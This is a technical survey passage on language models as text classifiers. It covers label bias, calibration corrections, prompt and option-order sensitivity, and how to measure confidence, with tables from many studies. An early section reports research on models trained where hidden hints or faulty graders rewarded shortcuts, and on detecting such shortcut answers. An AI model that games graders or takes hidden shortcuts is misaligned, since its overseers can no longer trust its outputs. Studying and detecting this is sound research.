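In one part of the study, an ordinary classification task, GPT-5.4 graded answers as right or wrong. When the prompt contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, the model graded all 480 responses correctly. When the prompt also described the hidden constraint, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint did not apply. A strong model from 2026 can thus follow a misleading cue almost every time, at least when the cue is in the instructions and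 looks like part of the grading standard.

Written reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied two small Qwen models on mathematics and code. Some prompts contained a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. In other experiments, they trained the models in settings that rewarded shortcuts through a hidden hint or a faulty grader.

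After each reasoning step, they measured how committed the model already was to a final answer, by how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible outputs. Commitment tended to be high from the start when the model used a shortcut, and to build up gradually when it didn't. For mathematics problems with a hidden hint, this measure separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.87. Asking the model for its confidence at each step worked much less well, with an AUROC between 0.33 and 0.59 in five of six settings, where 0.5 is chance.

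Early commitment is less surprising when the prompt contains the answer than when it contains a cue like "sent back", which only makes one label more likely. It would take a separate test to show whether a classifier also settles on a label before it starts to explain itself. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could measure the probability of each label after every sentence of the explanation, on pairs of texts with and without the cue.

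## Tests that change the prompt or the label names

To sort reviews with a language model, a user has to write a prompt, name the categories and list them in some order. These choices don't change the reviews, so prompts that mean the same thing should produce equivalent labels. A review labelled "positive" when the choices are "positive" and "negative" should be labelled "good" when they are "good" and "bad". Researchers test this by keeping the text fixed and varying the prompt, so any change in classification must come from the form of the prompt.

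Many of these changes come from label bias, a model's tendency to predict certain labels over others. This bias is similar from one text to the next, so a user can estimate it without labelled data and correct for it.

### Common words as label names

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a classifier by comparing the probabilities of the label names. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict labels more often when their names were more frequent in Google's word counts, with a correlation of 0.67. That figure comes from only 14 labels, which also differ in other ways, such as how broad their meanings are.

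Prompts with solved examples introduce two further biases, towards labels that are frequent among the examples and towards labels that come near the end. In one test on film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the same examples. A zero-shot prompt avoids both biases because it has no examples, but predictions are still biased towards common label names.

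### Dividing by the score for an empty text

Zhao and colleagues correct for label bias with a method they call contextual calibration. They put a text with no content, such as "N/A", into the prompt and record the probability of each label. They then divide the probabilities for each real text by these values. If $\varnothing$ is the empty text, the corrected probability of label $y$ for text $x$ is

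$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid \varnothing)}$$

Suppose a model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and gives a review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes from positive to negative. It changes because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for "N/A", which has no content.

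With two labels, the correction only moves the threshold. In this example, a review now counts as positive if the model gives that label a probability above 0.7, instead of 0.5. For one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 was 94% accurate with the best threshold, which was 0.68. The model had separated good reviews from bad ones quite well, but the usual threshold was in the wrong place.

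The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest GPT-3 models tested. TREC contains questions labelled by the type of answer they call for, and the last two datasets test natural language inference (NLI).

| Dataset | 2.7 billion parameters: before | After | 175 billion parameters: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.7 | 63.2 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| DBpedia | 36.0 | 38.7 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
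| TREC | 31.0 | 38.8 | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| SST-2 | 57.2 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| CommitmentBank | 44.6 | 50.0 | 30.4 | 48.2 |
| RTE | 44.8 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |

The largest gains are on AG News and DBpedia, where the large model had done worse than the small one before the correction. That suggests the prompt suited the large model badly. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used a different prompt for AG News, and the 175-billion-parameter model reached 75.4% without any correction. A better prompt therefore raised accuracy about as much as the correction did.

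### Synonyms that take probability from the label

A model that generates text spreads its probability over every possible continuation, so different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" gets little, although it is the only sensible option. In text classification, a label such as "joy" may lose probability to "happiness" and "delight" in the same way.

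Their remedy is to score each label by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable the label becomes once the model has the text. They estimate the label's usual probability from a short neutral string $d$, typically the end of the prompt:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid d)}$$

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0002 after the string "the answer is:" alone, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001. "Puddle" is the more probable answer to the question, but the question made it only 10 times more probable, compared with 100 times for "whirlpool bath". Dividing the first probability by the second is nearly the same calculation as contextual calibration. The main difference is that Zhao and colleagues keep the whole prompt and replace the text with "N/A", whereas Holtzman and colleagues keep only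 a fragment of the prompt.

For the largest GPT-3 model, the new score raised zero-shot accuracy from 63.6% to 71.4% on SST-2 and from 47.2% to 58.4% on TREC. On AG News, it lowered accuracy for three of the four model sizes, but by less than one percentage point for the largest.

To test whether competition between synonyms was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The original version gives the model "The bar closed because" and compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The reversed version gives it each reason and measures the probability of "the bar closed". The model scores the same words each time, so synonyms can't compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the correct answer's log-probability score from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left it at about −12 in the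 reversed one.

The results for the whole dataset are less convincing. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of the plain probability score, reversing the questions should raise it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. All the scoring methods gave identical results on the reversed questions, which Holtzman and colleagues count in favour of their explanation. But the results had to be identical, because dividing every option's score by the same number doesn't change which is highest. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may hide some of the improvement.

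The same reversal works for classification. Cook and Song describe Gen-Z, a method that computes how probable the text is given each label. The text is the same length for every label, so a long name no longer lowers a label's score.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test for whether synonyms could have changed a prediction. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the prediction would stay the same even if all of that outside probability went to the runner-up. In the kettle example from the first section, "positive" had 0.30, "negative" had 0.10 and other continuations had 0.60. The gap was only 0.20, so synonyms of "negative" could in principle have changed the label. If a prompt that lists the permitted labels moves the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.25, only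 0.02 is left outside and synonyms can't change the label.

### Long label names

Multiplying token probabilities puts long label names at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often on the ten Yahoo topics. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the $n$-th root of the probability of a label with $n$ tokens:

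$$p_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

Length normalisation can overcorrect, because once a model has produced the beginning of a familiar phrase, the rest is almost certain. Suppose "Sports" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and "Business & Finance" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.043. Taking the cube root raises this to 0.35, more than three times the score of "Sports", even though "Business" was less likely than "Sports" as the first token. Llama 3.1 did overpredict "Business & Finance" after normalisation. Cook and Song's method avoids this by scoring only the points where labels diverge, which leaves out the two nearly certain tokens.

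Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose normalising each label's score, then dividing it by that label's normalised score for an empty text. If the empty-text scores are 0.04 for "Sports" and 0.30 for "Business & Finance", the corrected scores are 2.5 and 1.2, so "Sports" is chosen. The next table gives their zero-shot macro F1 out of 100, averaged over eight datasets with 4 to 150 labels.

| Model | Plain probability | Length normalisation | Division by empty text | Both |
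|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28.1 | 23.2 | 3.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 16.8 | 4.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 33.5 | 5.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 24.9 | 5.7 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.0 | 30.8 | 7.0 | 47.6 |

Length normalisation alone made four of the five models worse. With division alone, all five models scored exactly 10.0 on AG News, which has four equally common labels. A classifier that gave every text the same label would get the same score.

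Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that long labels have tiny probabilities after an empty text, so dividing by them produces enormous scores. They illustrate this by adding the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth sentiment label. For a customer who says that a product changed their life, division alone gives the Dickens label a probability of 0.99. With normalisation as well, "very positive" gets 0.81 and Dickens 0.04. Length may not be the whole explanation, because Holtzman and colleagues used a similar ratio and it usually helped on multiple-choice questions with answers of several words. They divided by the answer's score after a short fragment of the prompt, and the nonsense texts in the 2025 study may have been a worse reference.

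### Listing the labels in the prompt

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's prompts contained the text and the word "Label:", but no list of categories. Nothing in such a prompt indicates that the user wants "Business & Finance" and not "Economy", so the low scores reflect missing information as well as label bias.

Their tests with five solved examples support this reading. The combined correction lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News, whose four labels could all appear in the examples, and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5, which has five degrees of sentiment. The correction still helped a great deal on datasets with too many labels for five examples to cover.

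Cook and Song's prompts do list the permitted labels. Four of their five datasets also appear in the 2025 study, and their models include Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 from 2026. One of the rules they compared is a milder form of length normalisation that Google developed for machine translation. It divides a label's log-probability by

$$\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{0.6}$$

which is about 1.5 for a seven-token label, where full normalisation would divide by 7. Like the other rules, it made no difference to average accuracy. Label length therefore seems to matter very little for the accuracy of current models when the prompt lists the labels. The two studies don't separate the effect of the list from that of newer models, but adding the list costs almost nothing.

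### Option letters and their order

Many classifiers avoid long label names by giving each option a letter and asking the model for the letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on exam-style questions to see whether the letters affect the answer. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same position. A model that judged only the content would score the same wherever the answer was. The table shows zero-shot accuracy (%) on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

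| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 with the answers in their original order, but beat it when all the correct answers were moved to option A. The favoured letters varied between models, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data.

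The letter A usually labels the first option, so a model that favours A may prefer either the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters so that A could label any position, and by removing the letters and having the model give the option itself. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so most of its bias was a preference for letters. In some other models, such as LLaMA 30B, much of the bias remained without letters, so position mattered too. Telling GPT-3.5 to treat the options fairly did not reduce the bias, and asking it to reason step by step reduced it only to 4.5 points.

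A bias towards option A can be worse in text classification than in an exam. An exam's correct answers are spread over the letters, so the bias adds errors on all subjects. If a classification prompt always lists "complaint" as option A, the bias inflates the count of complaints in every batch of texts. Shuffling the options for each text makes this error more random, but it doesn't make the individual labels more accurate.

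A more thorough correction is to run the model on each text several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities for each option. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 when A is "complaint" and B is "praise". When the two are swapped, it gives A and B 0.5 each, so the average for "complaint" is 0.6. With $n$ options, rotating the list so that each option has each letter once takes $n$ runs per text, which takes little compute for two labels but a lot for the 77 labels of Banking77.

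PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, needs fewer runs because it does the full rotation only on a small sample, say 5% of the texts, to estimate the preference for each letter. It averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations, converts the averages back into probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, A gets $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.59$ and B gets $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.39$, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. Every other text needs only one run, and PriDe divides its letter probabilities by the sample's average preferences and rescales the results. If the average preferences are also 0.60 and 0.40, a text with 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B ends up with 0.45 and 0.55, so its label changes. For 1,000 texts with four options, PriDe takes 1,150 runs, compared with 4,000 for the full rotation.

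These experiments read the answer from the first token, either from its probability or from what GPT-3.5 wrote first. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust than such tests suggest when judged by the answers they write out. That is a good reason not to apply the numbers directly to a chatbot that answers in sentences. But some classifiers still read the probability of a single letter, including the open imitations of Jev and the language models in Aarab's benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' newest models date from 2023, so we can't infer from their results how large the letter bias is in current models.

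### Format, wording and instructions

The formatting of a prompt can by itself change the labels a model assigns. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts with solved examples and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B. A typical change of format will matter much less. More examples, larger models and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model was a poor guide to how well it worked for another, so comparing two models with the same prompt may partly measure which model the prompt suits.

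In *Beyond the Next Token*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured zero-shot accuracy with more than 30 plausible prompts on each of seven datasets. In one of their examples, the model strongly favours the label "tree" when the prompt ends in "It is a" and "insect" when it ends in "It is an", because each is the grammatical continuation.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets.

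| Model | Plain probability | Divided by "N/A" | Divided by an empty string | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 56.5 (10.2) | 58.5 (14.9) | 62.2 (9.0) | 68.7 (0.9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.3 (9.0) | 56.3 (9.5) | 55.8 (9.1) | 67.5 (6.0) |

Dividing by the score for an empty text raised average accuracy but hardly reduced the differences between prompts, and dividing by the score for "N/A" increased them. Holtzman and colleagues found a similar pattern on SST-2. Across 15 prompts, their score raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 72.5 to 74.8%, but the standard deviation fell only from 15.7 to 14.0 points. If the only problem with a poor prompt were that it favoured one label, dividing by that preference should have brought its accuracy close to that of a good prompt. Prompts must also differ in some other way, perhaps in how well the model can identify the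 task from them.

The last column of the table shows Qian and colleagues' own method. Models often begin an answer with a word such as "a", "so" or "very", and the first word depends heavily on how the prompt ends. The method therefore adds meaningless placeholder tokens after the prompt and also reads the label probabilities at these later positions. This nearly eliminated the differences between prompts for the 13-billion-parameter model, but was less reliable for the larger model, where the differences grew on two of the seven datasets.

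All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Current models are still sensitive to wording when it changes what the prompt asks for. The promised bonus in Wang and Song's study had this effect, as did the irrelevant constraint that misled the GPT-5.4 grader in *The Model Says Walk*. Neither result is label bias in the narrow sense, because a careful human annotator might also respond to such instructions. Dividing by the score for an empty text would probably not correct either result, since the grader's error depended on what the answers said.

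### When correcting label bias does harm

Dividing by the score for a content-free text assumes that the text is neutral, but a model might reasonably associate a review consisting only of "N/A" with a bored or dissatisfied customer. Zhao and colleagues compared several content-free texts on AG News, where accuracy without correction was 48.5%. It rose to 57.3% with "abc", 59.0% with "the", 64.5% with "N/A" and 65.5% with a string of random characters. Averaging over "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol gave 66.5%. In Qian and colleagues' tests, however, some choices lowered accuracy substantially. On ISEAR, a dataset of emotions, dividing by "N/A" lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 36.8% to 27.5%, while dividing by an empty string raised it to 41.1%. Without labelled texts, a user can't tell in advance whether a given choice will raise or lower accuracy.

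Later methods replace "N/A" with references intended to work better. Domain-context calibration uses random material from the dataset's own texts. Batch calibration averages the model's label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled texts and divides by those averages. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B with five solved examples in the prompt. With length normalisation, average macro F1 was 63.5 when they divided by the score for empty texts, 65.6 with domain-context calibration and 65.9 with batch calibration, compared with 54.2 for plain probabilities. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) introduced another successor. With four examples, it raised the average accuracy of Bloom, an open model from that year, to 78.5%, compared with 75.9% for contextual calibration and 71.7% for plain probabilities.

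Batch calibration has a different weakness, because it corrects an uneven average even when that average is right. Suppose 90% of a shop's reviews really are positive, and an unbiased model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.9. If a review has 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", dividing by the averages gives 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.2/0.1 = 2. After rescaling, "negative" has a probability of 0.69, so a review that was probably positive is classified as negative.

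All of these corrections implicitly assume that the labels are equally common. That is true of AG News and DBpedia, which makes them favourable tests, but it is rarely true of spam or hate speech. Several datasets in the 2025 comparison are unbalanced, and batch calibration improved macro F1 on those too. But macro F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, so a correction can improve it while mislabelling more texts overall.

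A user who knows roughly how common each label is can avoid this problem by multiplying the corrected probabilities by those shares and rescaling. In the first example, the corrected probabilities were 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative". If 70% of the reviews are positive, multiplying by 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaling restores the original 0.6 and 0.4. No correction was needed in that case because the model's preference matched the real distribution. A small random sample of hand-labelled texts is enough to estimate the shares roughly, although the task then requires some labelled data.

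Holtzman and colleagues' corrected score lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3% on the easier of two sets of school science questions. In this set, likely answers were more often right. Many of the correct answers were stock phrases, which the correction penalised for being familiar.

### Label bias and confidence

The name "contextual calibration" is confusing, because calibration usually means agreement between confidence and accuracy. Zhao and colleagues use it in the sense of zeroing a set of scales before weighing something. Suppose a classifier labels half of a balanced set of reviews positive, always reports 95% confidence and is right 75% of the time. It is badly overconfident but has no label bias. An empty text would presumably get 0.5 for each label, so dividing the classifier's probabilities by those values would leave its predictions and its overconfidence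 unchanged.

Methods that correct confidence usually leave each text's label unchanged, for example by lowering every 95% to 75%. Removing label bias changes labels, and it can raise or lower confidence as a side effect. In the first example, the label changed, but the model's confidence in its label only went from 0.60 to 0.61. Averaging over option orders tends to lower confidence, as Zheng and colleagues observed, because the runs often disagree.

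Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that their combined correction also makes confidence more reliable. They measured this by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.133 with the combined correction and 0.135 with length normalisation alone, so dividing by the score for an empty text barely reduced the error further. With division alone, the error was 0.635, because the classifier assigned high confidence to labels that were nearly always wrong.

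Removing label bias also doesn't correct a shortcut based on the text. If "sent back" leads a model to label the kettle review negative, dividing by the score for the empty text leaves that effect intact, because the empty text doesn't contain the phrase. With two labels, the correction can't change the order in which the model ranks the reviews from most to least positive, so if the kettle review ranked below a real complaint, it will still rank below it afterwards.

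## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers who label 10,000 reviews with a language model can use its confidence scores in two ways. They can take the scores literally and expect about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence to be right, which requires good calibration. They can also look for mistakes by checking the 500 labels with the lowest confidence, which requires wrong labels to have lower confidence than right ones. A classifier can have either property without the other.

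### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ predictions into groups $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ of similar confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. It then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and gets six of each ten right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the first group and zero for the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but subtracting accuracy from average confidence does. Here the difference is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, and its positive sign indicates overconfidence.

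The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in the chosen label and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right label adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The example has six right and four wrong labels at each confidence level, so the sum is 5.7, and dividing it by the 20 labels gives a score of 0.285.

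AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores are useless for finding mistakes.

The table compares three classifiers that all get the same twelve labels right and eight wrong.

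| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten labels, 0.6 for ten, as above | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 for every label | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 for right labels, 0.95 for wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.361 |

The classifier that always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify its mistakes. The one that reports 0.99 and 0.95 is badly overconfident, yet checking every label scored below 0.97 will find all eight mistakes. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate correct labels from mistakes, and here it ranks the more useful classifier last.

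*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) links calibrated confidence to selective classification, in which a model abstains on uncertain inputs and is more accurate on the rest. Choosing the least certain tenth of the texts requires only that they be ranked well by confidence. Calibration matters when the user wants a guarantee, such as at least 95% accuracy on the remaining labels.

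### Ways to get a confidence score

One measure of confidence is the token probability of the winning label, rescaled over the permitted labels as in the first section. Not every commercial provider gives access to these probabilities.

Repeated sampling estimates confidence from the model's answers alone. The user runs the same prompt several times with some randomness, takes the most frequent label, and uses its share of the answers as the confidence. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares its token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative" become 0.90 and 0.10, so the samples agree more often than they would under the original probabilities.

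Another method, P(True), shows the model the label it gave and asks whether the label is correct. The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Verbalised confidence can be a percentage or a phrase from a list, and the model can give it before or after the label.

### Eleven open-weight models

Cook and Song compared these methods on five datasets: customers' queries to a bank, commands to a virtual assistant, newsgroup posts, film reviews with five degrees of sentiment, and factual claims with evidence for or against them. The eleven models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives averages for nine of them, leaving out the two small Llama models.

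| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every label counts as 100%) | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Five-step verbal scale, before the label | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| Five-step verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
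| Probability of the full label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Probability of a single letter | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

If every label has 100% confidence, the ECE equals the error rate, 0.276. Sampling ten answers reduced it only to 0.254. With sampling, Gemma 4 31B had an AUROC of 0.515, presumably because its ten answers were nearly always the same.

Full-label probabilities are much better at picking out mistakes, but they are almost as overconfident as the samples. In the extreme case, Gemma 4 31B, the ECE was 0.192. Reporting 100% for every label would have given 0.199, so nearly all of the model's probabilities must have been close to 1. Its AUROC was still 0.763, so apparently even a difference as small as that between 0.999 and 0.98 is informative, although neither number is believable as a probability.

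The five-step scale has the lowest ECE. Its phrases run from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", and Cook and Song assigned them values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. The low ECE may be partly due to these values. A model with 72% accuracy that always answered "very confident" would be overconfident by 8 points if the phrase counts as 80%, but by 23 points if it counts as 95%.

Stated percentages did only slightly better than the five-step scale, with an AUROC of 0.658, although they allow far finer distinctions. This casts some doubt on Cook and Song's view that the scale's low AUROC comes mostly from its having only five steps, but the models may not use most of the available percentages.

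No method had a better average Brier score than 0.200, which is what a classifier with 72.3% accuracy would score if it reported 72.3% confidence in every label. Some individual models did better. Qwen 3.5 9B was right 75.1% of the time and scored 0.142 when Cook and Song used length-normalised probabilities from only the points where labels diverge. That combination also had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793, about as good as the commercial classifier Jev.

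Normalising over all the tokens instead raised the same model's ECE to 0.328. Overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate, which was 0.248, so the model must often have been underconfident. This makes sense because taking the $n$-th root brings the labels' scores closer together, especially when there are 77 or 151 labels.

Verbalised confidence also varies widely between models. For percentages given after the label, AUROC was 0.748 for Gemma 4 E4B but 0.531, barely above chance, for Qwen 3.5 4B. Replacing labels with single letters lowered accuracy but had little effect on AUROC, so letter probabilities are still a reasonable way to choose which labels to check.

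Cook and Song used one prompt per dataset and method, so some differences between methods may come from the prompts. All texts and prompts were in English, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. They tested sampling at only one setting, and more samples at a higher temperature might do better. They also didn't try temperature scaling, which uses labelled texts to adjust all of a model's probabilities together. They expect it to improve calibration without changing AUROC. The large gap in AUROC between full-label probabilities and sampling is the most secure result, since it appears in all nine models.

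### Hard and easy questions

Most research on confidence uses questions that test knowledge or reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models gave their confidence as numbers, after one worked example in the prompt. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where accuracy was 58.6%. On easier questions, which tested science and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

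These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which only difficulty changes. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For guesses within one year, the models reported 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 points between the two ranges, compared with 82 points for the actual probability.

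Michael and colleagues argue that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as difficulty changes. A model that reports around 75% confidence on everything will be overconfident when it is right half the time and underconfident when it is right 95% of the time. Their explanation does not require the model to have a preference for sounding certain.

The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. Michael and colleagues measured this by how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should and about 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six models without built-in reasoning and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also had a lower average ECE on LifeEval, at 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

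The reasoning models' advantage may not carry over to classification. A model that remembers roughly how long people live can calculate the probabilities needed for LifeEval, but there are no such statistics for calculating the probability that the kettle review is positive. Cook and Song did not allow their models to reason, so their study can't show whether the advantage carries over.

Overconfidence on hard tasks probably carries over, because the explanation applies to any task on which confidence varies less than accuracy. Cook and Song's results for three sizes of Gemma 4 fit this. With full-label probabilities, the models were right 63.9%, 72.9% and 80.1% of the time and had ECEs of 0.329, 0.228 and 0.192. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, their average confidence was 97%, 96% and 99%, so the least accurate model was nearly as confident as the most accurate.

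Whether a model appears underconfident on easy tasks will depend on how the user measures its confidence. A token probability of 97% can be at most 3 points too low. But Cook and Song's conversion treats "very confident" as 80%, so a model that says this on a sentiment task where it is right 95% of the time will count as underconfident by 15 points.

### Certainty in other languages

Words for confidence also mean different things in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included ten solved examples with phrases such as "I think it's". Crowd workers rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings did the same for Llama's.

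GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 39% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 49%. These rates partly reflect how often each model is wrong in general, so comparing answers within each model is more informative. Both Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or not, while GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain.

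GPT-4o used weak expressions of confidence in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers, although its accuracy was nearly the same in both languages (77% and 76%). If a company had the model classify messages in both languages and sent every hesitant answer to a human, it might therefore check far more Japanese messages than Mandarin ones without finding more errors. It can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each language, which requires some labelled texts in each. All three models are from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

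### When people disagree about the label

When a text or a category is ambiguous, people who understand both well can choose different labels. The result of a calibration test then depends on whose label counts as right.

Suppose 70 of 100 readers call the kettle review positive, and a dataset contains many reviews like it. One classifier assigns "positive" a probability of 0.7 on all of them, and another assigns it 1.0. If each label is the majority's choice, both classifiers are always right, so the one that assigns 0.7 is underconfident by 30 points and the other is perfectly calibrated. If each label is instead the choice of one random reader, both are right 70% of the time, so the one that assigns 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and the other is overconfident by 30 points.

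Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed the problem with majority labels on ChaosNLI, which has 100 further votes for each of a set of natural language inference items that had divided earlier annotators. Their oracle, which reports the exact share of votes for each label, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. This was worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, which was right on only 74% of the items.

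Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's probabilities $f_c(x)$ with the vote shares $\pi_c(x)$ for each text:

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

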